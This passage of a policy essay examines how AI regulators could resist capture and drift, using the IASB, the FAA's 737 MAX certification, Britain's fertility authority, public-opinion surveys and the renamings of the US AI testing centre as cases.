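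Separating the board from its funders did not protect it from governments. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European leaders and banks wanted relief from a rule that made banks report large losses as market prices fell. The European Commission threatened to change the rule for Europe on its own. The board gave way within days and skipped its normal public consultation. The change let banks move some investments into categories where price falls did not immediately reduce profits, and backdate the move to July. Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million in write-downs that quarter.

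The case for capture is fairly strong. The standards exist so that investors get the truth about companies' finances, the change let banks delay reporting bad news, and banks lobbied for it. A defender could answer that prices in a panic are a poor guide to an investment's value, and that American banks already had similar freedom. But a board that believed this could still have consulted the public first, even if only for a few weeks.

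The board was vulnerable because its standards have legal force in Europe only when the EU adopts them. An AI standards body would be in much the same position. If the US government alone could make the body's tests compulsory, the White House could threaten to ignore them whenever a test delayed an important American model. That danger might be smaller if several governments adopted the same tests, because no single government could then make the body irrelevant.

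### When a company checks itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) not only draws on the industry's expertise but has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf. It has far too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's designs best. Under the system the FAA used for the 737 MAX, Boeing chose many of these employees, paid them and managed them. By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the aircraft, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

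The 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed it to make small adjustments in rare conditions at high speed. In 2016 engineers extended it to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change did not learn of it, and pilots' manuals did not describe the software.

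Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people. A congressional investigation later uncovered an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure. The investigators also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

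Not all of this was capture. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, so the officials they deceived had not necessarily taken Boeing's side. The FAA's shortage of engineers also goes back to decisions by Congress. The overruling of experts is better evidence of capture, because FAA managers knew about the experts' objections and chose Boeing's position. Aircraft makers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law signed three weeks before the first crash, though this was too late to affect the aircraft's certification in 2017.

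Delegation had seemed to work well before then. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline, even though manufacturers did much of the certification work. That record gave officials some reason to trust the system. AI regulators have no comparable record, and the failure they most want to prevent may happen only once.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for the company's managers to interfere with them. An AI regulator that relied on developers' testers would need similar rules, along with enough staff to repeat some of the work. Random checks would catch widespread faking more reliably than a single fake. Suppose a developer reports 50 tests and the regulator repeats five at random. If the developer has faked ten of them, the regulator has about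 a 69 per cent chance of repeating at least one fake. If it has faked just one, the chance is 10 per cent. The regulator should therefore run the few most important tests itself every time. It should also ask about any late change to the model, however small the developer says it is.

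## Building rules on the public's norms

A regulator that reruns a developer's most important tests still has to decide how much danger to accept in a model that people find useful. To decide this, officials need to know what the public thinks, but polls, newspapers and campaign groups can give them very different impressions.

A settled norm is a standard that people keep applying when the news and the government change, and they criticise anyone who breaks it. Most people think, for example, that a company shouldn't sell something it has good reason to believe is lethal. A passing preference may disappear within months. If criminals used a model to shut down several hospitals, many people might want a ban on all new models that week and lose interest by the summer. An organised group, such as a trade association or a campaign, speaks for its members or funders, who may be few.

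A regulator should build settled norms into its rules where its mandate allows, because people will judge companies by them anyway. It should explain itself to people with a passing preference and check later whether they still hold it, since developers could not follow rules that changed with every news story. An organised group deserves an answer to its arguments, whatever its size. One engineer who shows that a test doesn't work gives officials a better reason to change it than 100,000 copies of the same letter. Officials will sometimes misjudge whether they are dealing with a settled norm, a passing preference or the view of an organised group. The AIDS activists who lobbied the FDA were an organised minority, and much of what they wanted later became ordinary practice.

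Even a settled majority view can overlook some people's interests. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that everyone may have an interest in freedom from harassment, yet a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a minority. A possible example comes from the British survey in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), where 39 per cent of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people. A regulator that looked only at the overall figure would miss that most Black and Asian people surveyed were concerned.

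### Do people want AI regulated?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report an October 2026 survey of 2,980 people, in which 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent of Republicans, 86 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of daily AI users held this view. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less.

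Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average was above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in India and South Africa. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so the ranking of countries is more informative than the overall level of agreement.

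The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey used a better sample than most. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, it invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel in late 2024, and 3,513 took part. When respondents chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent picked laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. NatCen summarises this as 72 per cent who "support laws regulating AI use", which is a slightly different claim, because someone can support a law and still feel uneasy, or feel reassured by a law they would not have asked for.

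### Who should do it?

Answers to this question depend much more on its wording. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Ada Lovelace poll, of 1,928 UK adults. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey of US voters for a Harvard research centre.

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, US, October 2026 | Which three bodies people most trusted to regulate AI | 48% independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies, 21% an international organisation |
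| MediaPost, US, reported October 2026 | About regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, late 2024 | Who should be most responsible for safe use | 58% an independent regulator, 58% the companies |
| Parker, UK, late 2025 | Whether independent regulation was important | 89% said it was |

A third of Americans supported a federal agency when the question offered other bodies as alternatives, and three-quarters did when the question called the agency bipartisan and apparently offered no alternative. Like "bipartisan", "independent" is hard to oppose, and only 1 per cent of Parker's respondents thought independent regulation was not at all important. Congress may also no longer be able to guarantee that an agency is bipartisan after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

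The two British results can be reconciled because people could evidently name more than one responsible party. It is sensible to hold a company responsible for its product and a regulator responsible for checking it. People under 45 leaned toward companies, and those over 55 toward regulators. Respondents disagreed much less about powers. In the 2024 survey, 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

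### Whom do people trust?

Americans want more AI regulation, but most do not trust the government to provide it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that in February 2026, 67 per cent of 5,119 adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported in September that 39 per cent of 2,140 adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

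Confidence in the government seems to be a passing attitude. Overall confidence hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but Democrats replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows.

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
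| All adults | 62% | 67% |

The obvious explanation is that a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found the same tendency abroad. In most of the 25 countries they studied, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to do so, with national figures ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

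Small changes in a survey's wording may also affect the answers. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. When Pew asked about the US government eleven months later, at most 39 per cent of Republicans had much confidence in it. Republicans may have lost confidence during the year, or they may trust their country more readily than its government.

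The belief that AI is moving too fast resembles a settled norm in some ways. Pew found 63 per cent agreeing in February 2026 and Labow 64 per cent in September, including majorities of both parties. The priority people give AI is less stable. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 to 21 per cent in ten months. An official might reasonably expect the wish for stricter rules to last but the political pressure behind it to rise and fall.

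None of these results shows a regulator where to set a threshold. In Parker's poll, 89 per cent agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a rule that took this demand literally would ban all of them. Officials can infer that people want the developer to carry the burden of proof, but not how much proof is enough.

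### Experiments on acceptance

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg tested three features of AI rules this way. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government control beat company control by only about 3 points, or roughly 51.5 to 48.5, and international rules beat national ones by a similar margin.

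People therefore seem to care much more about what AI regulation is for than about who runs it. The small preference for government came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment didn't offer a regulator independent of both government and industry, the option that came first in Navigator's poll, so it doesn't show how such a regulator would have done.

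*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* describes another conjoint experiment, in which 1,213 American adults each judged five proposals for government agencies to use algorithms in their decisions. The proposals varied in nine ways. People found an algorithm significantly more acceptable if those affected received notice and an explanation and could ask for a hearing, and if a human was involved in the decision.

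These findings apply only partly to AI regulators. A developer facing a fine, much like a person refused a benefit by an algorithm, will want notice, reasons and a hearing. But a rule about acceptable risk affects millions of people, and a regulator can't give each of them a hearing. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1915, when it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without hearing every owner. The closest substitute is a published explanation and a chance to comment before the rule takes effect.

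Good procedure may also matter less than officials hope. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several ways for a group to decide with the help of AI, and some participants accepted the process more readily when they could see how others had voted. One wanted "a sentence or two" about why a proposal had failed. Another said they trusted the process when a proposal passed and questioned it when one failed. These are individual comments, but *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, found in larger experiments that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on how it was reached. A consultation is therefore unlikely to win over many of the people it disappoints. All these experiments measure only perceived legitimacy.

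### How the public gets a say

American agencies mostly consult through "notice and comment". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) outlines the procedure, which would work roughly like this for a compulsory AI test.

1. The agency publishes the proposed test and its reasons.
2. Anyone may send written comments by a deadline.
3. The agency reads them and may change the test.
4. It publishes the final rule with answers to the significant objections.
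5. Someone whom the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency ignored a serious objection.

The last step gives this procedure its force, because an agency can reject every comment only if it gives reasons that a judge will accept. But the people who comment are rarely typical of the public, and some comments are fake. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules for internet providers in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favor of repeal, and one college student had generated 7.7 million against it. A language model could now make each fake comment different. This is a good reason to weigh comments by their arguments and to measure public opinion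 with proper surveys.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests having a chatbot explain a proposed rule and turn people's concerns into comments that officials can use. This could greatly widen participation. An AI regulator would have to choose its chatbot carefully, because if a developer supplied it, the developer's own model would be helping to phrase complaints about the developer.

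*Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risks. None made much effort to hear from a diverse range of people, and policymakers did not respond to citizens' concerns. Abiri recommends publishing what the public proposed, what changed and why. This takes little effort and makes it embarrassing for policymakers to change nothing.

Lay members give the public a more permanent presence than consultations do. They have no professional ties to the industry, sit on the regulator's board, and vote on every decision, including those too small or urgent for a consultation. But they depend on staff and experts for information, and after several years on the board they may come to think like them.

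A citizens' assembly is a larger version of the citizens' jury. Organisers invite people at random, select a group that resembles the population, and pay them to attend. Members hear from and question experts and campaigners, discuss the matter in small groups, and vote on recommendations. The authority should reply to the recommendations. Organisers usually set quotas because purely random selection can leave out small minorities. If a minority makes up 4 per cent of the population, an assembly of 50 chosen purely at random has about a 13 per cent chance (0.96⁵⁰) of including none of its members.

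A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, also uses a random sample and expert briefings, but participants don't have to agree. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the change shows what people might think if they knew more. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran one on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Rose, who worked on Meta's programme, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has since grown into a cross-industry effort. Rose also lists newer public exercises, including an assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

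### Did any of this change a rule?

Taiwan has perhaps the best example. By early 2024, scammers were using AI-generated fakes of famous people to advertise bogus investments. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in small groups in March, and most supported making platforms verify who had paid for an advertisement. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires this of large platforms and can make them liable for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the groups met, has traced the liability rule to a suggestion from one of them.

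The assembly probably affected the details of the law more than the decision to have one. Fraud was already a major political issue, and an earlier law had restricted anonymous investment advertisements. Rose also claims that Taiwan's experiments with digital participation helped raise citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. But much of the increase may have had other causes, since voters replaced the governing party in 2016 and Taiwan handled the first year of the Covid pandemic unusually well.

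Britain's Citizens' Biometrics Council, organised by the Ada Lovelace Institute, was much slower to have any visible effect. In 2021 its 50 members called for new legislation on technologies such as facial recognition and an independent body to oversee them. The Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) predicted that their work would "directly inform policy". Parker reports that in December 2025 the government was "finally consulting" on a legal framework for police use. Parker also reports that many police forces had lacked the confidence to use the newer technology without clear rules. That may have influenced ministers more than the citizens' council did.

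Companies can act faster, but they choose what to adopt. In 2023, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. When it released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used in training. Participants had no way to challenge the company's decision to leave out the others.

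### The fertility authority

Britain's fertility regulator had to turn a moral disagreement into rules that scientists could follow. In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived in a laboratory. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

The Warnock committee, which reported in 1984, asked how people ought to treat an embryo rather than when a human life begins. It found that people disagreed deeply about this but generally wanted some limits. A majority of the committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, while three members opposed all such research. At about 14 days the first trace of the future spine appears, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also favoured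 a limit in days because anybody could count them. The committee therefore based its rule on the public's norm that there should be a limit, and chose the number itself. An AI regulator could do the same, although a model's dangerous abilities are far harder to measure than days.

The recommendation took six more years to become law. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. In 1990, after a long public argument and a campaign by scientists and patients, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The first vote had not reflected a settled national view.

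The 14-day limit has lasted more than three decades. For most of that time it was easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory that long. Two teams came close in 2016, and scientists began pressing for a longer limit. In late 2024 the regulator supported an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can grant.

That regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began work in 1991. The law forbids doctors and embryo researchers to chair it. Together with people who fund such research, they must hold at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other seats, which leaves outsiders in the majority. Parliament wrote these rules into the statute, so the authority, unlike FINRA, can't ask a supervisor to let it drop that majority.

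The Carnegie Council article calls the authority one of Britain's two most trusted regulators and links this trust to its plain, informative website. The website may help, but the public might trust the authority anyway because it oversees a popular treatment and has avoided major scandals.

Its best-known consultation concerned mitochondrial donation. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass on fatal diseases. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg, so the child inherits a very small amount of DNA from a third person. In 2012 ministers asked the authority to find out what people thought. It used workshops where members of the public met twice and learned about the science, a survey of nearly 1,000 people, open meetings, a patient group and a questionnaire that anyone could answer.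 In 2013 it advised that there was general support, provided the treatment was safe enough and closely regulated.

In an open consultation in 2014, by contrast, about 1,150 of some 1,850 responses opposed the UK health department's draft regulations on mitochondrial donation. Ministers went ahead, and in February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 in a free vote. The regulations require the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license each clinic and approve each case. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

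### Does the public know enough?

Critics of participation can point to the Ada Lovelace survey, in which only 18 per cent of people had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits. People cannot have a settled view of something they have never heard of, so a poll on how to regulate it would mostly record first reactions. Frontier models raise harder questions, such as how well test results predict behaviour after release.

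Part of the answer is to ask people only what they are competent to judge. Rose wants the public to define values and priorities and experts to work out the technical means, much as Hershovitz's argument about authority suggests. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also proposes giving citizens' groups expert advisers where the stakes are high. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, so ignorance doesn't explain the demand for rules. However, well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. They may be better informed, or they may receive a larger share of AI's benefits.

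The division between values and facts is also less clear than Rose implies. A citizens' assembly can't sensibly choose between a 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of disaster without knowing how uncertain the estimates are. The mitochondrial workshops are encouraging because people who started with no knowledge of the subject discussed both the science and the ethics, and attached conditions to their support. But they met twice to consider one treatment. An assembly on frontier AI would need longer, and might have to meet again when the models changed.

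### Asking after the decision

A regulator may make a decision first and then consult the public only to make it look democratic. Cohen and Suzor describe how technology companies do this, sometimes unintentionally, by inviting comments on a narrow question late in development and leaving contentious matters off the agenda. A regulator could similarly ask the public how developers should report test results, but not whether they should be allowed to sell untested models. In Britain, half the respondents to the Ada Lovelace survey already felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 84 per cent of those in Parker's poll worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs first.

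Some critics thought the mitochondrial consultation was of this sort, and the fact that the government proceeded when most written responses were opposed appears to support them. But people decide for themselves whether to answer an open consultation, and those opposed on principle had the strongest motive to write. The workshops and the survey were better guides to general opinion. The authority also couldn't approve the treatment by itself. Members of Parliament were free to reject the regulations, and 128 voted to do so.

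*The urban right to AI* proposes safeguards against capture by organised interests, including pay for participants, rotating membership, independent facilitators and published rules for making the decision. These make a consultation fairer, but the authority still chooses the question. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people to be able to challenge decisions from outside the official process. To do this, people need the means to organise, institutions that can check those in power, and information that does not come from those in power. An AI regulator could help by publishing its test results and funding public-interest groups to examine them.

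A regulator can also make its good faith easier to check. Before a consultation opens, it could list what it is willing to change, include rejecting the whole proposal as an option, and let an outside body choose the participants. When NIST finishes its guidance on measuring uplift, readers can compare the final text with the draft, but they will learn much more if NIST also explains which comments it rejected.

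## How officials drift from their mandate and from the community

Even if NIST explains why it rejected each comment on its uplift guidance, its testers could be applying that guidance five years later in ways that neither Congress nor the public wanted. Political scientists call this drift. Officials cause some of it, and politicians and new technology cause the rest, so a control that works against one kind of drift can fail against another.

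### Four kinds of drift

In bureaucratic drift, officials move policy away from what the politicians who passed a law had agreed on. The standard analysis is *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. Suppose Congress orders tests for "dangerous" models with hacking and biological weapons in mind. If the evaluators worry more about manipulative chatbots and start failing models for flattery, they may be within the wording of the law, but they have departed from what Congress agreed on.

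Coalitional drift happens when new politicians move an agency away from the mandate their predecessors gave it. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out this danger in a 1989 commentary on that work. A later majority or president can undo a law without repealing it, by cutting the agency's budget or choosing a head who dislikes its work. Protecting officials from later politicians tends to leave them freer to follow their own preferences, while tighter political control tends to make it easier for the next government to change the agency's course.

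Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effects change because the world has changed. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described it in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). American social programmes mostly survived attempts to cut them, but they protected people less as employers dropped health insurance and jobs became less secure. Hacker thought this drift was often deliberate, because people who cannot repeal a programme may still be able to block updates to it. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot get a computation threshold repealed might lobby to keep it at a level that its new, more efficient models never reach.

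Finally, officials' shared standards can move away from the community's. Officials might obey the statute, satisfy the government and update their tests every year, and still accept risks that would horrify most people. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes such a case. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted more damage. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called the process "the normalization of deviance" and argued that the people involved had largely followed NASA's own procedures.

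Something similar could happen to people who test AI. By December 2025, staff at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model they had tested. A tester who sees the same flaw in every model could easily start to regard it as normal. There is no evidence that the institute's staff have done so, but people inside an organisation are badly placed to notice when this happens.

### A model of drift on a line

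AI policy can be placed on a scale from 0, where there are no rules, to 10, where no developer may release a model without a licence. In a hypothetical case, the House wants 5, the Senate wants 7, and they enact 6 as a compromise, but the officials who will run the new agency want 9. How far those officials can move policy towards 9 depends on some strong assumptions.

- Everyone wants policy as close as possible to their own position, and a point too high is as bad as a point too low.
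- Everyone knows everyone else's position.
- The agency acts first, and Congress can respond only with a new law, which both chambers must pass.
- The statute is vague enough for courts to accept whatever the agency does.
- For now, the president signs every bill that Congress passes.

If the agency moves policy to 7, the House wants to return to 6, but the Senate has exactly what it wants and blocks the bill. If the agency moves policy to 8, both chambers prefer anything between 6 and 8, so they pass a new law, and the agency might end up with 6.5. Its best choice is therefore to stop at 7. No new law can pass while policy lies between the positions of the two chambers, so officials have this freedom because legislators disagree. If both chambers wanted 6, the agency could not move policy at all.

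Now suppose a new president wants policy at 1. The president can veto bills and, as most American presidents probably can since *Trump v. Slaughter*, replace the agency's head. The new head stops enforcing most of the rules, so policy falls to 1 even though the statute hasn't changed. Both chambers want to go back to 6, but the president vetoes their bill.

Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so the outcome depends on the member in each chamber whose vote would complete the two-thirds. Suppose that member wants 3 in the House and a stricter policy in the Senate. The House member would vote to raise any policy below 3, so the new head has to stop at 3 to avoid an override. Policy falls to 1 only if more than a third of one chamber wants 1 or less, or votes with the president out of loyalty.

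| Who runs the agency | Where policy ends up | Distance from the bargain of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected officials who want 9 | 7 | 1 |
| A president's appointee who wants 1, with no override possible | 1 | 5 |
| The same appointee, when the deciding House member wants 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An appointee of a president who wants 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows why Horn and Shepsle's trade-off has no general solution. Legislators who expect a president at 5.5 would keep the bargain's outcome closest to 6 by leaving the agency under presidential control. If they fear a president at 1, they would rather protect the agency's officials from presidential control, even though those officials disagree with them.

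The model simplifies real politics. Its single line can show how strict someone wants tests to be, but not whether they also want the results made public. Congress has little time, so it may ignore an agency's move that it could reverse. The model also uses 6 as its benchmark without any justification for why 6 was right. If AI systems became much more dangerous after Congress voted, an agency at 7 might be doing what both chambers would now ask for.

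### Three names for one testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute's job was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month.

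On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. The center would still test models under voluntary agreements, but concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine adversaries' AI for back doors and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

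Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. The centre kept its tests for hacking and weapons, but it now also had to help protect American companies from foreign regulators, an awkward duty for a body that judges those companies' models.

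In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and dropped him within days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns was dropped because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in another direction, and that sources said it chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The department chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

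Fall left after three months. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and an official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one.

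The centre stopped publishing its test results during the same period. It had released evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026, several people familiar with the matter said the administration had told it to stop publicly reporting what leading models could do (relayed in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The news came about a week after Trump's executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

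Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June that open findings help other researchers, and asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026) complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre still publishes guidance, including the November draft on uplift.

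In autumn 2026 CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that the centre might now alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

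NDTV noted that the White House had left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) out of Gold Eagle, a project launched in July to coordinate reports of security flaws, although the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, took part. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, up from its present $10 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

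Obernolte also sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, which a House committee advanced on 25 June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. If enacted, the bill would give the centre its first mandate that a president could not rewrite alone.

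### Drift, or a change that voters chose?

One president set the centre's priorities, and another, whose party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, changed them. Elections are supposed to have effects like this. The centre's own staff did not choose the new direction, so the change is not bureaucratic drift. It is coalitional drift only loosely, because Congress had never passed a law creating the centre and there was no legislative bargain to undo.

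Four questions can help to tell a proper democratic change from drift.

1. Did someone with the legal power to set the body's priorities make the change?
2. Did that person announce it and give reasons?
3. Did it change the body's goals while leaving its findings of fact alone?
4. Can legislators and voters still get the information they need to judge the change and reverse it?

If the answer to the first question is no, someone exceeded their authority. Answering no to any of the others does not prove a bad motive. But voters cannot endorse a change that officials hide from them, and winning an election does not entitle a president to change findings of fact.

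| Change | Legal power? | Announced with reasons? | Findings left alone? | Can the public judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's new name, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| US centre's new name and mandate, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Probably | Accounts conflict | Unknown | Partly |
| End of public test results, June 2026 | Probably | No | Unknown | No |
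| Informal reporting to the White House, 2026 | Probably | No | Unknown | No |

The British case is the easiest to judge. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle was an elected politician in charge of the department, and he explained the change in public. The institute also continued to work on safety after the change. It went on publishing results that embarrassed developers, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

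A minister can act within their authority and still make a poor decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the decision to drop bias from the UK AI Security Institute's work. Bias mainly harms minorities, so a minister who follows majority opinion can easily neglect it. Parliament did not vote on the change because the AI Security Institute has no statute to amend. Without a statute, one minister could easily create the body and another could just as easily redirect it.

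Lutnick's renaming of the American institute also passes, whatever one thinks of the new priorities, but the order to stop publishing does not. There may be a good reason for the order, since detailed results about hacking could help attackers. However, the public learned of it from anonymous sources, and the 2025 statement had put the centre in charge of *unclassified* evaluations, for which secrecy is hardest to defend. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the informal reporting line is harmless coordination or could let a White House aide soften a report before anyone else reads it.

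### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Rost uses this definition to grade AI governance on information, debate and judgement. Rost rates the FDA's system for AI medical devices "strong" because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and reports of malfunctions, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and officials can recall a device. Governance of software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend rates lower. The maker of the best-known product has kept its method a trade secret, and neither the maker nor the courts that use it have to answer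 for errors in any regular forum.

The US testing centre looks weak on all three parts of accountability: information, debate and punishment. Less information about it was available after June 2026. There has been some debate, but the members of Congress who wrote letters could not compel a reply. Congress could punish the centre by cutting its budget, but the centre is already understaffed, and losing $10 million would mostly hurt the people who want more testing.

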